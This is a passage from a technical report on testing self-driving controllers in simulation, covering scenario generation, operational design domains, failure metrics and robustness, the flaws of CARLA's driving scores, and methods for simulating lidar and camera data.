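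RoadLogic first turns the description into a state machine, a diagram of stages with conditions for moving between them. It treats the road as a grid, with cells one metre long and one lane wide, and time as a series of steps. A logic solver looks for a sequence of moves that meets all the conditions without a collision, which gives a list of waypoints for each car. A motion planner drives the cars through the waypoints in a simulator with realistic physics, and a monitor checks the finished run against the state machine. If the run does not match the description, RoadLogic discards it and makes a new plan.

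Bartocci and colleagues generated ten runs for each of seven descriptions, and all 70 matched their descriptions, usually after a few minutes of computing. But the runs for each description were very similar, because the solver tends to find a new plan by changing only the last step of the previous one. To get more variety, they drew values such as the starting gap at random before calling the solver. Some of these attempts timed out or produced runs that did not match.

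*Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (2026) also uses a solver, to avoid the wasted draws of rejection sampling. A solver can find valid scenes even when they are very rare, but those scenes are not a fair sample unless the tester takes extra steps.

One RoadLogic run met every condition for overtaking without containing a real overtake. Car A moved left and got ahead, then car B changed lanes too and ended up behind it. The description did not require B to stay in its lane. Bartocci and colleagues added that condition, but a tester would have to notice such a run before knowing to add it.

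Descriptions of this kind are also hard to use for testing a learned controller, because they specify what every car does, including the ego vehicle. In RoadLogic, a motion planner drives all the cars towards the waypoints it receives, but a tester cannot order a learned controller to overtake. If the controller stays behind the slower car, the run does not match the description, even though the controller may have driven well. It is safer to describe only the ego vehicle's start and route, and the behaviour of everyone else.

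RoadLogic supports only highway-style roads, a small number of vehicles and part of the language, so it cannot yet handle a junction like the one above.

### The conditions the car is meant for

Before choosing variables, a tester needs to know the conditions the system was designed for. These conditions, such as certain types of road, weather and times of day, make up its operational design domain. The definition in the standard ISO 34501, quoted in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025), also includes the presence or absence of particular kinds of traffic.

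*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains that ASAM's OpenODD format sorts these conditions into scenery, environment and dynamic objects. "Environment" is narrower here than elsewhere in this report and covers only conditions like weather and lighting. In the format's restrictive mode, the domain excludes anything not listed, and in its permissive mode, the domain includes it. If horses are not listed, a scene with a horse is outside a restrictive domain and inside a permissive one. A developer with a restrictive domain can dismiss a failure involving the horse as out of scope, but the car still needs some way to avoid driving where horses are.

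Software can check parts of a written domain description. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) translates the description into logical formulas. A solver can then detect contradictions in it and decide whether a particular situation falls inside the domain. A tester could use the second check to filter generated scenes.

The domain gives the limits but not how often each condition occurs, and test results can depend heavily on those frequencies. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that is right for 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who reverses the numbers measures 86%. With the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%, which either tester could have calculated by reweighting the results. Similarly, a controller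 that drives worse at night will score better if most of the test scenes are in daylight.

To test in a realistic mix of conditions, the tester would ideally know how often every combination occurs. Ten variables with five values each have almost ten million combinations. Wiesbrock's method requires only the frequency of each value on its own, which is 50 numbers, plus rules for how the variables depend on each other. An algorithm then works out the frequencies of the combinations. His worked example is an automatic train-driving system.

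If 20% of driving happens in rain and 30% in the dark, anything from 0% to 20% could happen in both, and the figure is 6% only if rain and darkness are independent. A tester estimating how often the controller fails needs to get such figures right. They matter much less for falsification, which only searches for failures, and there it makes sense to include far more rainy nights than occur in reality.

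### Impossible scenes and rare ones

Constraints should remove scenes that cannot happen or that no driver could handle. Undrivable scenes are easy to create by accident when the number of objects varies. The obstructed track is 1.6 units wide, and the car and each obstacle are 0.2 wide. Three obstacles side by side across the track leave 1.0 units of free space in four gaps, so at least one gap is 0.25 or wider and the car fits through. Four obstacles leave 0.8 units in five gaps, which can all be 0.16 wide, so the track can be completely blocked and a crash would not be the controller's fault. Even with three obstacles, the car may be unable to reach the gap in time, so the safest check is to look for a path that a car with the same steering and brakes could follow.

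A tester can just as easily exclude too much. Fremont and colleagues' general scenes kept every car within 10 degrees of the direction of traffic, which is reasonable for most images but leaves out wrong-way drivers and cars that have spun round. RoadLogic's background rules forbid cars to collide or to stop completely once they have started, so it cannot produce a pile-up ahead of the ego vehicle. Scenic's ban on overlaps could exclude a cyclist holding on to a truck if their bounding boxes intersect, though the tester can switch off the ban for a particular object.

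A sensible policy is to use hard constraints only to exclude scenes that are physically impossible or have no safe way through, and to give unusual scenes a low probability. The tester can then raise that probability to search for failures and lower it again to estimate how often they occur.

### Failures outside the description

A search can find only the failures that its description of the environment can express, however many simulations it runs. Elimelech and colleagues' formalism allows obstacles of any radius, but their experiments used only one radius, so they could not have found a crash that happens only with larger obstacles. Reflective hallway surfaces made Ivanov and colleagues' lidar-driven car crash four times as often, but a description that lists only the positions of walls would leave those surfaces out.

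Crash statistics are a good source of ideas about what to include. Viswanadha and colleagues wrote a library of Scenic programs based on a list of typical pre-crash situations from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. But such lists come mostly from human drivers, who are unlikely to hit a wall because its surface is reflective. For a camera or lidar controller, the tester should also include conditions that affect the sensor, such as low sun, glass, wet asphalt and dirt on the lens, if the simulator can reproduce them. Each new variable makes the space larger and the search slower, and driverless fleets still encounter situations that nobody thought to describe.

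## Defining what counts as a failure

When a simulated run ends, a program has to decide whether the car drove acceptably, because nobody can watch the thousands of runs a search may need. "Drives safely" is too vague for a program to check, so the tester has to replace it with conditions on things the simulator records, such as positions, speeds and contacts.

### The task as a formula

For the small lidar-driven car on the winding track, Elimelech and colleagues wrote the task in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what is true at different times. In slightly simplified form, it is

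$$\Diamond(\text{car inside end zone}) \;\wedge\; \Box\,\neg(\text{car touches obstacle}) \;\wedge\; \Box\,\neg(\text{car touches shoulder}).$$

The diamond means "at some moment in the run", the box "at every moment", $\wedge$ "and", and $\neg$ "not". The formula requires the whole car to be inside the end zone at some moment and never to touch an obstacle or the shoulder, the area beyond the edge of the track. "Car" means the car's whole outline, so touching an obstacle with one corner is a failure.

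The two "never" conditions are safety conditions, and a car that stayed parked at the start would meet both. The end-zone condition is a liveness condition, meaning that something good must eventually happen, and it catches a controller that stops halfway. A checker can report a safety violation at the moment of contact, but it must wait until the run ends to report a liveness violation, because the car might still arrive. The tester therefore has to set a time limit, and if the limit is too short, slow driving will count as failure.

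A checker for this formula returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This output identifies counterexamples but can't be used to tell which of two passing scenes came closer to failing.

### Robustness

Signal temporal logic extends the notation with numerical thresholds and time limits, such as "within 2 seconds". In *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019) used this logic to write driving requirements ranging from "do not collide" to a comfort rule against repeatedly pressing and releasing the brake.

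A checker can also calculate the robustness of a run, written $\rho$. For a single condition at a single moment, robustness is the margin by which the condition holds, or minus the margin by which it fails. A few rules extend this to whole formulas:

$$\rho(\neg\varphi) = -\rho(\varphi), \qquad \rho(\varphi \wedge \psi) = \min\big(\rho(\varphi), \rho(\psi)\big), \qquad \rho(\varphi \vee \psi) = \max\big(\rho(\varphi), \rho(\psi)\big),$$

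$$\rho(\Box\,\varphi) = \min_t \rho(\varphi, t), \qquad \rho(\Diamond\,\varphi) = \max_t \rho(\varphi, t).$$

Here $\vee$ means "or". The rule for "and" takes the smaller margin because both conditions must hold. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the run, and "eventually" takes the largest because the condition only needs to hold once.

Suppose a car produces these invented distances, in metres, on a short track with one obstacle:

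| Time (s) | Gap to obstacle | Gap to track edge | Rear bumper past finish line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 0.9 | −30.0 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.7 | −20.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −10.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.8 | −3.0 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The smallest gap to the obstacle is 0.4, the smallest gap to the edge is 0.6, and the best value at the finish line is 1.5. The robustness of the run is the minimum of these, 0.4, so the car passed with 40 centimetres to spare. If it had stopped permanently at 3 seconds, the best value at the finish line and the robustness would both have been −3.0.

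Any other run whose distances all differ from these by less than 0.4 metres would also pass. This guarantee does not extend to similar scenes, because a small change in the scene can produce a very different run. For example, if the tester moves the obstacle by 10 centimetres, the controller may steer around the other side of it.

In a simulator with realistic physics, a car that hits an obstacle bounces off it or pushes it along, so the gap between them never falls much below zero. Tuncali and colleagues count any gap below a small threshold as a collision. The robustness of a crash is then never lower than minus that threshold, and a scrape scores about the same as a head-on impact.

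### Scores that mislead a search

Many search methods use the score from one run to choose the next scene, so a badly designed score can lead the search to the wrong scenes even if it identifies every failure correctly.

The simplest score is the minimum distance between the car and anything it could hit, but this does not account for speed. A car that creeps past a parked van with 30 centimetres to spare scores worse than one that brakes hard from 100 km/h and stops 2 metres behind a truck, though the second car was in more danger. A search that minimises distance will therefore find tight gaps, including many that the controller handles well. Minimum distance also cannot detect a car that stops and never reaches its destination.

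Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a car doing 15 m/s that is 20 metres behind another doing 10 m/s has 4 seconds left. If both cars are doing 30 m/s with 2 metres between them, the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite, even though a touch of the front car's brakes would cause a crash. The score is infinite for every scene in which the gap is constant or growing, so a search cannot use it to rank those scenes by danger. The calculation also assumes that both cars keep their present speed and direction, so it gives a false alarm when a car approaches a wall on the outside of a bend and is about to turn.

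Some scoring systems reduce time to collision to a pass-or-fail threshold. *iPad* (2025) gives a planned path zero on this measure if time to collision drops below 1 second at any point in a 3-second forecast. That works for grading but is of little use to a search, because 1.1 seconds and 10 seconds get the same score.

Robustness covers the whole specification, including the finish line, but because it is a minimum, it reflects only the worst condition at its worst moment. Suppose the simulator had ended the run above as soon as the car was 0.2 metres past the line. The robustness would have been 0.2, and a search could move the obstacle until the gap shrank from 0.4 to 0.25 metres without changing the score. The units also matter, because stopping 3 metres short of the line scores far worse than any collision. A tester can reduce both problems by dividing each margin by a typical value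 for that quantity, or by searching for violations of each condition separately.

Elimelech and colleagues add that robustness can be hard to calculate and generally needs continuous quantities. Running a red light, for example, has no obvious margin. They also note that optimisers can perform much worse on complicated specifications, because robustness may no longer change smoothly with the input.

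### Collisions no driver could avoid

Even a correct specification can produce useless counterexamples. Tuncali and colleagues warn that "do not collide" is too strict when the test software also controls other vehicles, because the software can make them ram the car. They suggest applying the rule only to static objects, or adding assumptions about when the car should be able to avoid a crash. To apply such assumptions, the tester needs a way to recognise unavoidable collisions.

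One way to check whether a scene can be driven safely is to have a reference driver attempt it. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) does this with a rule-based program that reads the true positions of objects from the simulator. If the reference driver gets through cleanly, a safe run exists, but the driver may have avoided a pedestrian hidden behind a van, whom no camera could have detected in time. A crash proves little, because the reference driver may be at fault. In a later experiment, a version of this program hit a vending machine at the edge of its lane in all 36 runs, though it always had at least 2.32 metres of free width. A learned controller, HiP-AD, got past the machine cleanly in 20 of its 36 runs.

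A kinematic check calculates whether the car could physically have avoided the collision. At 20 m/s and with maximum braking of 8 m/s², a car needs $20^2/(2 \times 8) = 25$ metres to stop. If an obstacle appears 15 metres ahead, braking alone cannot prevent a collision. But at 20 m/s the car takes 0.75 seconds to cover that distance, and with a sideways acceleration of 6 m/s² it could move $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 6 \times 0.75^2 \approx 1.7$ metres to the side, which may be enough to miss the obstacle.

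*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines braking distances with this kind of sideways escape to generate crashes that were physically avoidable. It assumes an instant reaction and the hardest possible braking. If the car in the example needed half a second to react, it could move only 19 centimetres sideways, so the check will count as avoidable some collisions that no real controller could prevent. The formula also considers only the two vehicles involved, although the space the car would swerve into may be occupied. Adding generous reaction times and margins, however, would make the check discard crashes that a good driver would have avoided.

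Every collision becomes unavoidable shortly before impact, so a check of whether the car could have avoided it should start when the car could first have detected the hazard. If the controller was already driving too fast for the visibility at that point, the crash still counts as a controller failure.

A tester can also measure the geometry in advance. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) labelled a corridor passable if it was at least 2.30 metres wide, which is the car's 1.84-metre body width plus 23 centimetres on each side for mirrors and clearance. This label does not depend on any driver's skill, but the tester chooses the margin. One controller drove three times without contact through a 2.07-metre corridor labelled blocked. Advance measurements can also be wrong about the simulated scene. Of 23 objects considered for one experiment, seven passed every advance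 check and then tipped over, rolled away or sank through the road. A tester also cannot use geometry to determine whether a gap in moving traffic is long enough.

Unavoidable collisions can still be worth testing. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025) puts abnormal situations that could lead to accidents in a separate category, to find out which ones a controller can manage. Testers could use unavoidable collisions to measure how much a controller slows down before impact, as long as they don't count these collisions as ordinary failures.

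### How a score can reward a crash

Researchers who compare controllers often use the driving score from CARLA's public competition, the Leaderboard. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines it for a single route as

$$\text{driving score} = R \times \prod_j p_j,$$

where $R$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes and each infraction $j$ multiplies the score by a penalty $p_j$. The penalty is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a static object and 0.70 for running a red light.

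Bulat and colleagues tested controllers on a road with a parked car on each side, and moved the two cars closer together until they closed the road completely. In corridors the researchers had labelled blocked, a camera-driven controller called SimLingo never stopped, and it hit the parked cars in all 12 runs. Its average driving score there was 52.2, higher than the averages of 37.8 to 40.6 for the controllers that stopped every time.

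The ranking follows from the formula. Suppose the blockage is 39% of the way along the route. A car that stops there and waits commits no infractions. Its run ends after 180 seconds without action, with no further penalty for being stuck, and it scores 39. A car that forces its way through and finishes the route after hitting one vehicle scores 100 × 0.60 = 60. If it hits both vehicles, it scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 36. With one collision, forcing a way through scores higher than waiting whenever the blockage is in the first 60% of the route.

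That may also be why BridgeDrive, another controller that never stopped, averaged only 36.1. Two runs of the same test with identical settings scored 53.7 and 32.2. The lower score is 0.60 times the higher, which is the ratio that one extra collision with a vehicle would produce.

The Leaderboard has since adopted a different penalty. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the product becomes

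$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j},$$

where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ is 0.70 for hitting a vehicle. Forcing a way through now scores 58.8 with one collision and 41.7 with two, so both beat stopping at 39.

CARLA's developers changed the formula in March 2025 to solve the opposite problem. Competitors had found that they could score higher on long routes by stopping early. If a car hits one vehicle in every tenth of the route, the old formula gives 7.2 for stopping after two tenths and 0.6 for finishing. The new formula gives 8.3 for stopping and 12.5 for finishing. *SimLingo* (2025) points out that short routes also remove the incentive to stop early, but the blocked corridor shows that a car on a short route can still score higher by continuing.

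How a benchmark treats slow driving also affects its scores. *SimLingo* reports that most models drove very slowly under the Leaderboard's first version, which didn't penalise slowness, and that driving slowly made other road users much easier to deal with. Bench2Drive, a widely used set of 220 short CARLA routes, reports speed separately from the driving score. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, the same model gets a higher driving score this way than under rules that penalise slowness.

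A stricter formula can prevent a controller from making up for a crash with progress. *Driving on Registers* (2026) scores planned paths with a formula that multiplies the whole score by zero if there is an at-fault collision. Comfort, progress and time to collision are weighted terms, so a controller can offset a low score on one with a high score on another. This formula is better for ranking controllers, but it requires a definition of "at fault" and gives all at-fault crashes the same score.

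### Separating the decision from the skill

A driving score combines whether the controller attempts a passage with whether it gets through without contact. To separate the two, Bulat and colleagues built seven scenario families in CARLA, each varying one factor and keeping the rest of the scene constant.

The parked cars form one family, with twelve corridor widths from 3.64 metres down to zero. In three other families, roadside objects narrow a corridor or stick out into the lane by varying amounts, but the car always has room to pass. A fifth family changes the object, from a traffic cone to a trampoline, and always leaves about 8 metres free. In the last two, the car has to turn left across oncoming traffic, and the researchers vary the speed or spacing of the oncoming cars.

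Scoring for the left turns used measurements of the gaps in traffic that actually occurred before the car entered the oncoming lane. A gap counted as usable if the car could cross from a standstill with half a second to spare. If even a car already rolling could not cross with that margin, the gap was labelled as one where the car should wait. Cases in between were scored separately.

The researchers ran six learned controllers and a rule-based expert three times on nearly every version. One of the learned controllers, PlanT 2.0, receives the true positions of objects instead of sensor data. For each controller and family, they plotted commitment and competence against the varied factor $x$. Commitment is the share of runs in which the controller attempts the passage, and competence is the share in which it passes without contact. A boundary is a point where either curve crosses one half.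 A region with high commitment and low competence is dangerous because the controller keeps attempting a passage it rarely completes without contact.

TFv6, which drives by camera, lidar and radar, had a commitment boundary of 2.82 metres and a competence boundary of 2.84 metres between the parked cars. It therefore attempted almost exactly the widths it could manage, although it refused a third of the runs in passable corridors. SimLingo and BridgeDrive attempted every width. SimLingo passed cleanly only when the gap was at least 3.38 metres wide, and BridgeDrive pushed a parked car up to 55 metres.

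To summarise the results, Bulat and colleagues calculated decision accuracy, which gives equal weight to the two kinds of case:

$$\text{DA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big( P(\text{clean pass} \mid \text{passable}) + P(\text{stop} \mid \text{blocked}) \Big).$$

For the left turns, a gap the controller can use counts as passable, and a gap where it should wait counts as blocked. Decision accuracy below is the average over the three families in which stopping is sometimes right. A controller that always stops scores 0.50, and so does one that always goes and passes every passable version cleanly. The other columns cover only the blocked corridors between the parked cars.

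| Controller | Driving score, blocked corridors | Stops in 12 blocked runs | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based expert | 37.8 | 12 | 0.74 |
| TFv6 | 39.1 | 12 | 0.60 |
| PlanT 2.0 (first of three versions) | 44.0 | 3 | 0.56 |
| TF++ | 40.6 | 12 | 0.49 |
| HiP-AD | 39.2 | 11 | 0.44 |
| SimLingo | 52.2 | 0 | 0.28 |
| BridgeDrive | 36.1 | 0 | 0.26 |

The controllers that stopped for parked cars rarely waited for traffic. At the 29 gaps that were too short, the expert waited 13 times, TFv6 six times, BridgeDrive three times, and the other learned controllers never. TF++ therefore had a decision accuracy of only 0.49, even though it stopped at every blocked corridor.

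The controllers also behaved oddly in the families without a blocked version. When a vending machine and two waste bins stood near the lane, TFv6 did not continue in 20 of 36 runs, including some in which nothing stuck out into the lane. In the narrow corridor between a vending machine and barriers, TFv6, TF++ and BridgeDrive made 42 passes without contact. In 15 of these, they cleared a barrier by less than the 13 centimetres allowed for a mirror, yet their driving scores were between 86 and 97. A robustness score would have shown how close those runs came to failure.

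The order at the top of the table is uncertain because the 95% intervals for the expert (0.67 to 0.81) and TFv6 (0.53 to 0.68) overlap slightly. Setting the safety margin for gaps anywhere from 0 to 1 second, or counting the 2.07-metre corridor as passable, changed the order in the middle of the table but left the expert and TFv6 at the top and SimLingo and BridgeDrive at the bottom. More runs would narrow the intervals, but testing all seven controllers already takes about 220 hours on one GPU.

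Decision accuracy can also rise while a controller gets worse in a dangerous way. Bulat and colleagues used the same method on a warehouse robot, and further training raised its decision accuracy from 0.34 to 0.50. The retrained robot passed every passable gap cleanly but no longer stopped at any blocked one. Testers should therefore report the two halves of the formula separately.

### Changing one thing between two runs

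Varying a width in small steps gives a precise boundary, but only for one kind of difficulty. Fail2Drive tests more kinds, each under only two conditions. It has 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. One route in each pair is empty or contains a standard CARLA situation. The other has the same road, starting points and traffic but introduces something unfamiliar, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The 17 types of change also include unusual obstacles, badly parked cars, partly covered stop signs and harmless objects that the car should ignore.

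Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned controllers on altered routes and measured the success rate, the share of routes completed without an infraction. It fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms, or about 15 percentage points. SimLingo's success rate, for example, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%, a relative drop of 30.6%, or 24.3 percentage points. The rule-based reference driver's fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, so nearly all the altered routes were solvable.

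The pairs can show which cue a controller depends on. PlanT 2.0 avoided a standard construction site with a combined driving and success score of 100, but its score fell to 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. TF++ depended on the sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 without it.

A relative drop can be misleading for a controller that was already poor. TCP, the oldest controller, lost only 0.8% of its driving score on the altered routes, but it started at 24.7 out of 100. For some types of change, the altered and matching routes also differ in difficulty. When something blocks the whole road, the matching route is an empty road, so the drop reflects the harder task as well as the unfamiliar object. Gerstenecker and colleagues remove the blockage after 60 seconds, so a car that stops and waits can finish the route and count as a success.

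The most extreme blockage was a wall across the road, usually printed with a photograph of a road. The four strongest controllers scored around 100 on the empty road and 0 with the wall. Several treated the picture as a continuation of the road. TF++ also hit the wall, although a photograph should not affect its lidar readings.

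## Choosing how to simulate camera and lidar data

The photographed wall was in CARLA, where a game engine rendered the camera frames and computed the lidar scans. A controller perceives the simulated world only through these frames and scans, so a mistake in them changes the test. The sensor simulator is the software that produces them. It replaces the real sensors, which are the $h$ in $z = h(x, e)$.

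A tester can build a virtual world by hand in a game engine, reconstruct one from recordings of real drives, or use a generative network to produce the camera and lidar frames. A tester can also skip the frames and simulate the output that a later part of the driving system would compute from them.

### What a lidar simulator has to get right

The usual lidar on a car is a vertical stack of lasers that spins about ten times a second. The stack has between 16 and 128 lasers, according to *SplatAD* (2024), a paper on simulating cameras and lidar together, and many lidars pack the lasers more tightly in the directions where detail matters most. This beam pattern determines how many points land on a distant object. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 50 metres away spans about 2 degrees vertically. About ten beams hit that person if the beams are 0.2 degrees apart, but only one or two if they are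 1.3 degrees apart.

Each lidar beam stops at the first solid surface it hits, so the simulator needs every object's shape to work out where points fall and which areas behind the object stay empty. Glass is an exception because, at most angles, the pulse passes through a car window without returning a detectable echo.

Many other pulses go missing. *Review of the Learning-based Camera and Lidar Simulation Methods* (Haghighi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts the range of a typical automotive lidar at about 50 metres for surfaces that reflect 10% of the light and 120 metres for surfaces that reflect 80%. At 80 metres, a white van may therefore produce plenty of points while a black car leaves a hole in the scan. Shiny surfaces can deflect the pulse, as they did in the hallway where Ivanov and colleagues' racing car crashed. The strength of an echo, called its intensity, varies with distance,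 material and the angle at which the beam hits. Lidar images often include intensity as a second value in each pixel, so a controller may have learned to rely on it.

The last effect comes from the car's own motion. One turn of the lidar takes about a tenth of a second, and the car keeps moving during it. If the turn starts at time $t_0$ with the sensor at position $\mathbf{c}_0$ and moving at velocity $\mathbf{v}_0$, a pulse fired at time $t$ leaves from

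$$\mathbf{c}(t) = \mathbf{c}_0 + (t - t_0)\,\mathbf{v}_0.$$

A car travelling at 20 m/s moves 2 metres between the first and last pulses of a lidar scan. This distorts the scan unless software corrects for it, and the motion of other vehicles adds further distortion. *Analyzing Infrastructure LiDAR Placement with Realistic LiDAR Simulation Library* (2022) shows examples in which walls and vehicles appear thicker than they are. Real scans can also contain ghosts, which are points where no object exists.

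### Game engines and ray casting

A game engine stores the world as 3D models made of triangles, with a material for each surface, plus lights and weather. At every time step, CARLA moves the vehicles and pedestrians. To produce a camera image, the engine then finds the triangles visible from the camera and calculates the colour of each pixel from the material and the light. Finally, it adds the flaws of a real camera, such as darker corners, grain, glare around bright lights and an exposure that takes time to adapt to the dark. The tester can set the resolution, field of view, lens distortion and shutter speed.

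For lidar, CARLA uses ray casting. It sends out a straight line for each laser in each direction and records the first surface the line hits. The number of points per laser in each step is

$$\frac{\text{points per second}}{\text{steps per second} \times \text{number of lasers}}.$$

CARLA's *Sensors reference* lists default lidar settings of 32 lasers, 56,000 points a second and ten turns a second. That makes 5,600 rays per turn, and CARLA discards 45% of them at random, which leaves about 3,100. The Velodyne HDL-64E, a common lidar on research cars, returns about 110,000 points per turn. The default range is also only 10 metres. A tester who keeps these defaults may find many failures caused by the simulated lidar rather than the controller.

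CARLA's simulated lidar leaves out some of the physics whatever the settings. It calculates intensity only from the distance and how strongly the air absorbs light, so a black tyre and a white van at the same distance get the same value. It can drop weak echoes more often than strong ones, but the weak echoes are simply those from farther away. It can also add random errors to the measured distances, but not to the beam directions. According to *Mind the Domain Gap* (2025), HELIOS++, a simulator for laser surveying, uses a more detailed model that calculates the reflected energy from how much light each material reflects and how it scatters that light.

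CARLA also freezes the world during each time step. If the lidar makes a full turn in one step, all the points come from the same instant, so the scan lacks the motion distortion of a real one. Shorter steps reduce this problem. If the lidar turns 10 times a second and the simulator runs 100 steps a second, each step covers 36 degrees, and a car doing 20 m/s moves 20 centimetres between steps. The simulator then has to run the physics ten times as often as it would with one step per turn.

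Casting more rays also takes more computation. *What is a LiDAR?*, a guide from the maker of the Unity game engine, gives the amount as roughly the visual complexity of the scene times the number of rays per scan times the scan rate. A scan with 64 lasers, each fired in 2,048 directions, needs 131,072 rays, or about 1.3 million a second at ten scans a second.

A game engine's main advantage is that its world doesn't depend on any recording or sensor. The tester can put any object that has a 3D model anywhere, approach it from any side and get its exact distance from the car at every simulation step. The tester can also repeat random effects by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random sequence. CARLA's lidar has its own seed for noise and lost points, as *LidarDescription 8h source* shows.

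The main drawback is that artists have to make everything in the scene. Their work costs thousands of dollars per city block, and the result still has less variety than a real street.

### Rebuilding recorded drives

Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *LiDARsim*, replaced the artists with recordings from a fleet of lidar-equipped cars. They built each street from about three drives:

1. **Align the scans.** Software places all the scans in one coordinate system, accurate to centimetres, and removes anything that moves.
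2. **Build the surfaces.** It keeps one point in every cube 4 centimetres wide, estimates which way the surface faces from neighbouring points, and puts a small disc there. Each disc keeps the recorded intensity, distance and beam angle.
3. **Collect the vehicles.** From 25-second recordings, it gathers the points on each vehicle. A car usually records only part of another vehicle, so the software adds a mirror image of the points to complete the shape. This produced a library of more than 25,000 objects.
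4. **Cast the rays.** The tester places vehicles from the library on the street, and the simulator casts rays from the moving sensor. It updates the other vehicles' positions 360 times during each turn.
5. **Remove lost returns.** A neural network estimates the chance that each ray returns, using information such as distance, angle and recorded intensity. The simulator then decides at random, with those chances, which points to keep.

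The last step was necessary because the real lidar returned about 10% fewer points than ray casting predicted. To find out whether it matters which points are dropped, Manivasagam and colleagues trained vehicle detectors on simulated scans and tested them on real ones. Random dropping, which is CARLA's default, barely helped. A detector scored 69.2 out of 100 when the simulator kept every point and 69.4 when it dropped 10% at random. It scored 71.6 with the learned method and 72.3 when the simulator dropped exactly the rays that the real lidar had lost.

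Vehicle shape made a bigger difference. Replacing the recorded vehicle models with 140 computer-aided design (CAD) models lowered the score from 71.6 to 65.9. A detector trained on real scans scored 75.2, so even the best simulated scans were less effective for training.

LiDARsim also compares its simulator, on a public dataset, with CARLA's lidar at the time, which used crude collision outlines instead of detailed vehicle shapes. A detector trained on CARLA's scans scored 20.0, which rose to 57.4 with the detailed shapes. Training on LiDARsim's scans gave 84.6, and training on real data from the same dataset gave 88.1. CARLA's low score was largely due to its crude geometry, which a tester can fix.

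*Learning to Simulate Realistic LiDARs* (2022) models lost returns without rebuilding the street. It uses camera images to learn which materials return a lidar pulse and how strongly, and its training method separates the effect of the material from random sensor noise.

#### From discs to neural scenes

LiDARsim's discs have no colour, so it cannot produce camera images. Later methods learn a single model of the scene that produces both camera and lidar data. UniSim and NeuRAD use neural radiance fields, in which a network stores what is at each point in space. To find the colour of a pixel, the simulator follows a ray from the camera, looks up many points along it and blends the results. UniSim models the sky, the fixed background and each moving vehicle separately, and produces front-camera images and 360-degree lidar scans. NeuRAD produces camera images in all directions as well, and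 models the sensors more closely. Both are slow because they look up so many points for each ray.

SplatAD is fast because it uses Gaussian splats, the soft-edged blobs that *Abstract Rendering* used for proofs. Each blob has a position, a shape, an opacity, a colour and a list of learned numbers for other properties. Software starts with a rough set of blobs and adjusts them until the rendered frames and scans match the recorded ones. SplatAD attaches the blobs of a moving vehicle to a box around it, so the tester can move the vehicle by moving the box.

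To render a camera frame, the simulator projects the blobs onto the image, sorts them from near to far and blends them:

$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i} (1 - \alpha_j).$$

Here $c_i$ is the colour of the $i$-th blob and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity at that pixel. If the nearest blob has an opacity of 0.6 and the next has 0.5, the nearest contributes 60% of the colour and the next contributes half of the remaining 40%, which leaves 20% for whatever is behind them. A small network then adjusts the colours for the viewing angle and the particular camera.

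For lidar, the simulator converts each blob's position $(x, y, z)$ into a compass direction, a height angle and a distance:

$$\phi = \operatorname{arctan2}(y, x), \qquad \omega = \arcsin(z/r), \qquad r = \sqrt{x^2 + y^2 + z^2}.$$

To simulate lidar, *SplatAD* blends the Gaussian blobs that represent the scene along each beam, following the uneven spacing of the lasers. It also predicts the intensity of each return and which beams return nothing. To reproduce motion distortion, it shifts each blob by its apparent velocity multiplied by the time at which the beam fires. Many cameras record an image row by row, which causes a smaller distortion of the same kind, and the same correction works for them. *SplatAD* reports rendering about ten times as fast as the radiance-field methods, with equal or better quality.

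Many other splat-based methods produce only camera frames, even when they use recorded lidar points to build the scene. The simulators HUGSIM and NVIDIA's AlpaSim let a controller drive through reconstructed scenes. AlpaSim's standard source of camera frames is NuRec, NVIDIA's commercial reconstruction software.

#### Where the recording runs out

A reconstruction contains only what the recording car's sensors picked up. If the car drove past a parked van, the far side of the van is unknown. When the controller takes a different path from the recording car, the rendered frames can have blurred or missing areas, double images and pieces of scenery floating in the air. Pedestrians are difficult to reconstruct even on the recorded path, because their limbs move and most methods treat each object as rigid.

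*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) measured this decline on paths that controllers drove in AlpaSim, rendering the same paths with both NuRec and OmniDreams, NVIDIA's generative model. It scored the videos by Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares statistics of simulated clips with those of real ones, with lower scores being better. The two models' scores were similar near the recorded path, but farther away NuRec's got worse quickly while OmniDreams's changed much less.

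FVD measures how closely generated video resembles real driving video overall, so a generated street with an invented shopfront can score well. The result shows that OmniDreams's video stays realistic away from the recorded path, but not that it matches the actual street. NVIDIA also trained a version of OmniDreams to clean up NuRec's frames, and that version also has to infer what belongs in the gaps.

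NVIDIA's tests with AlpaSim count a collision or road departure only if the car is within 4 metres of the recorded path. This is a sensible precaution for reconstructed scenes, but it means that if a controller swerves 5 metres off the path and hits a tree, the collision isn't counted.

### Generating the next frames

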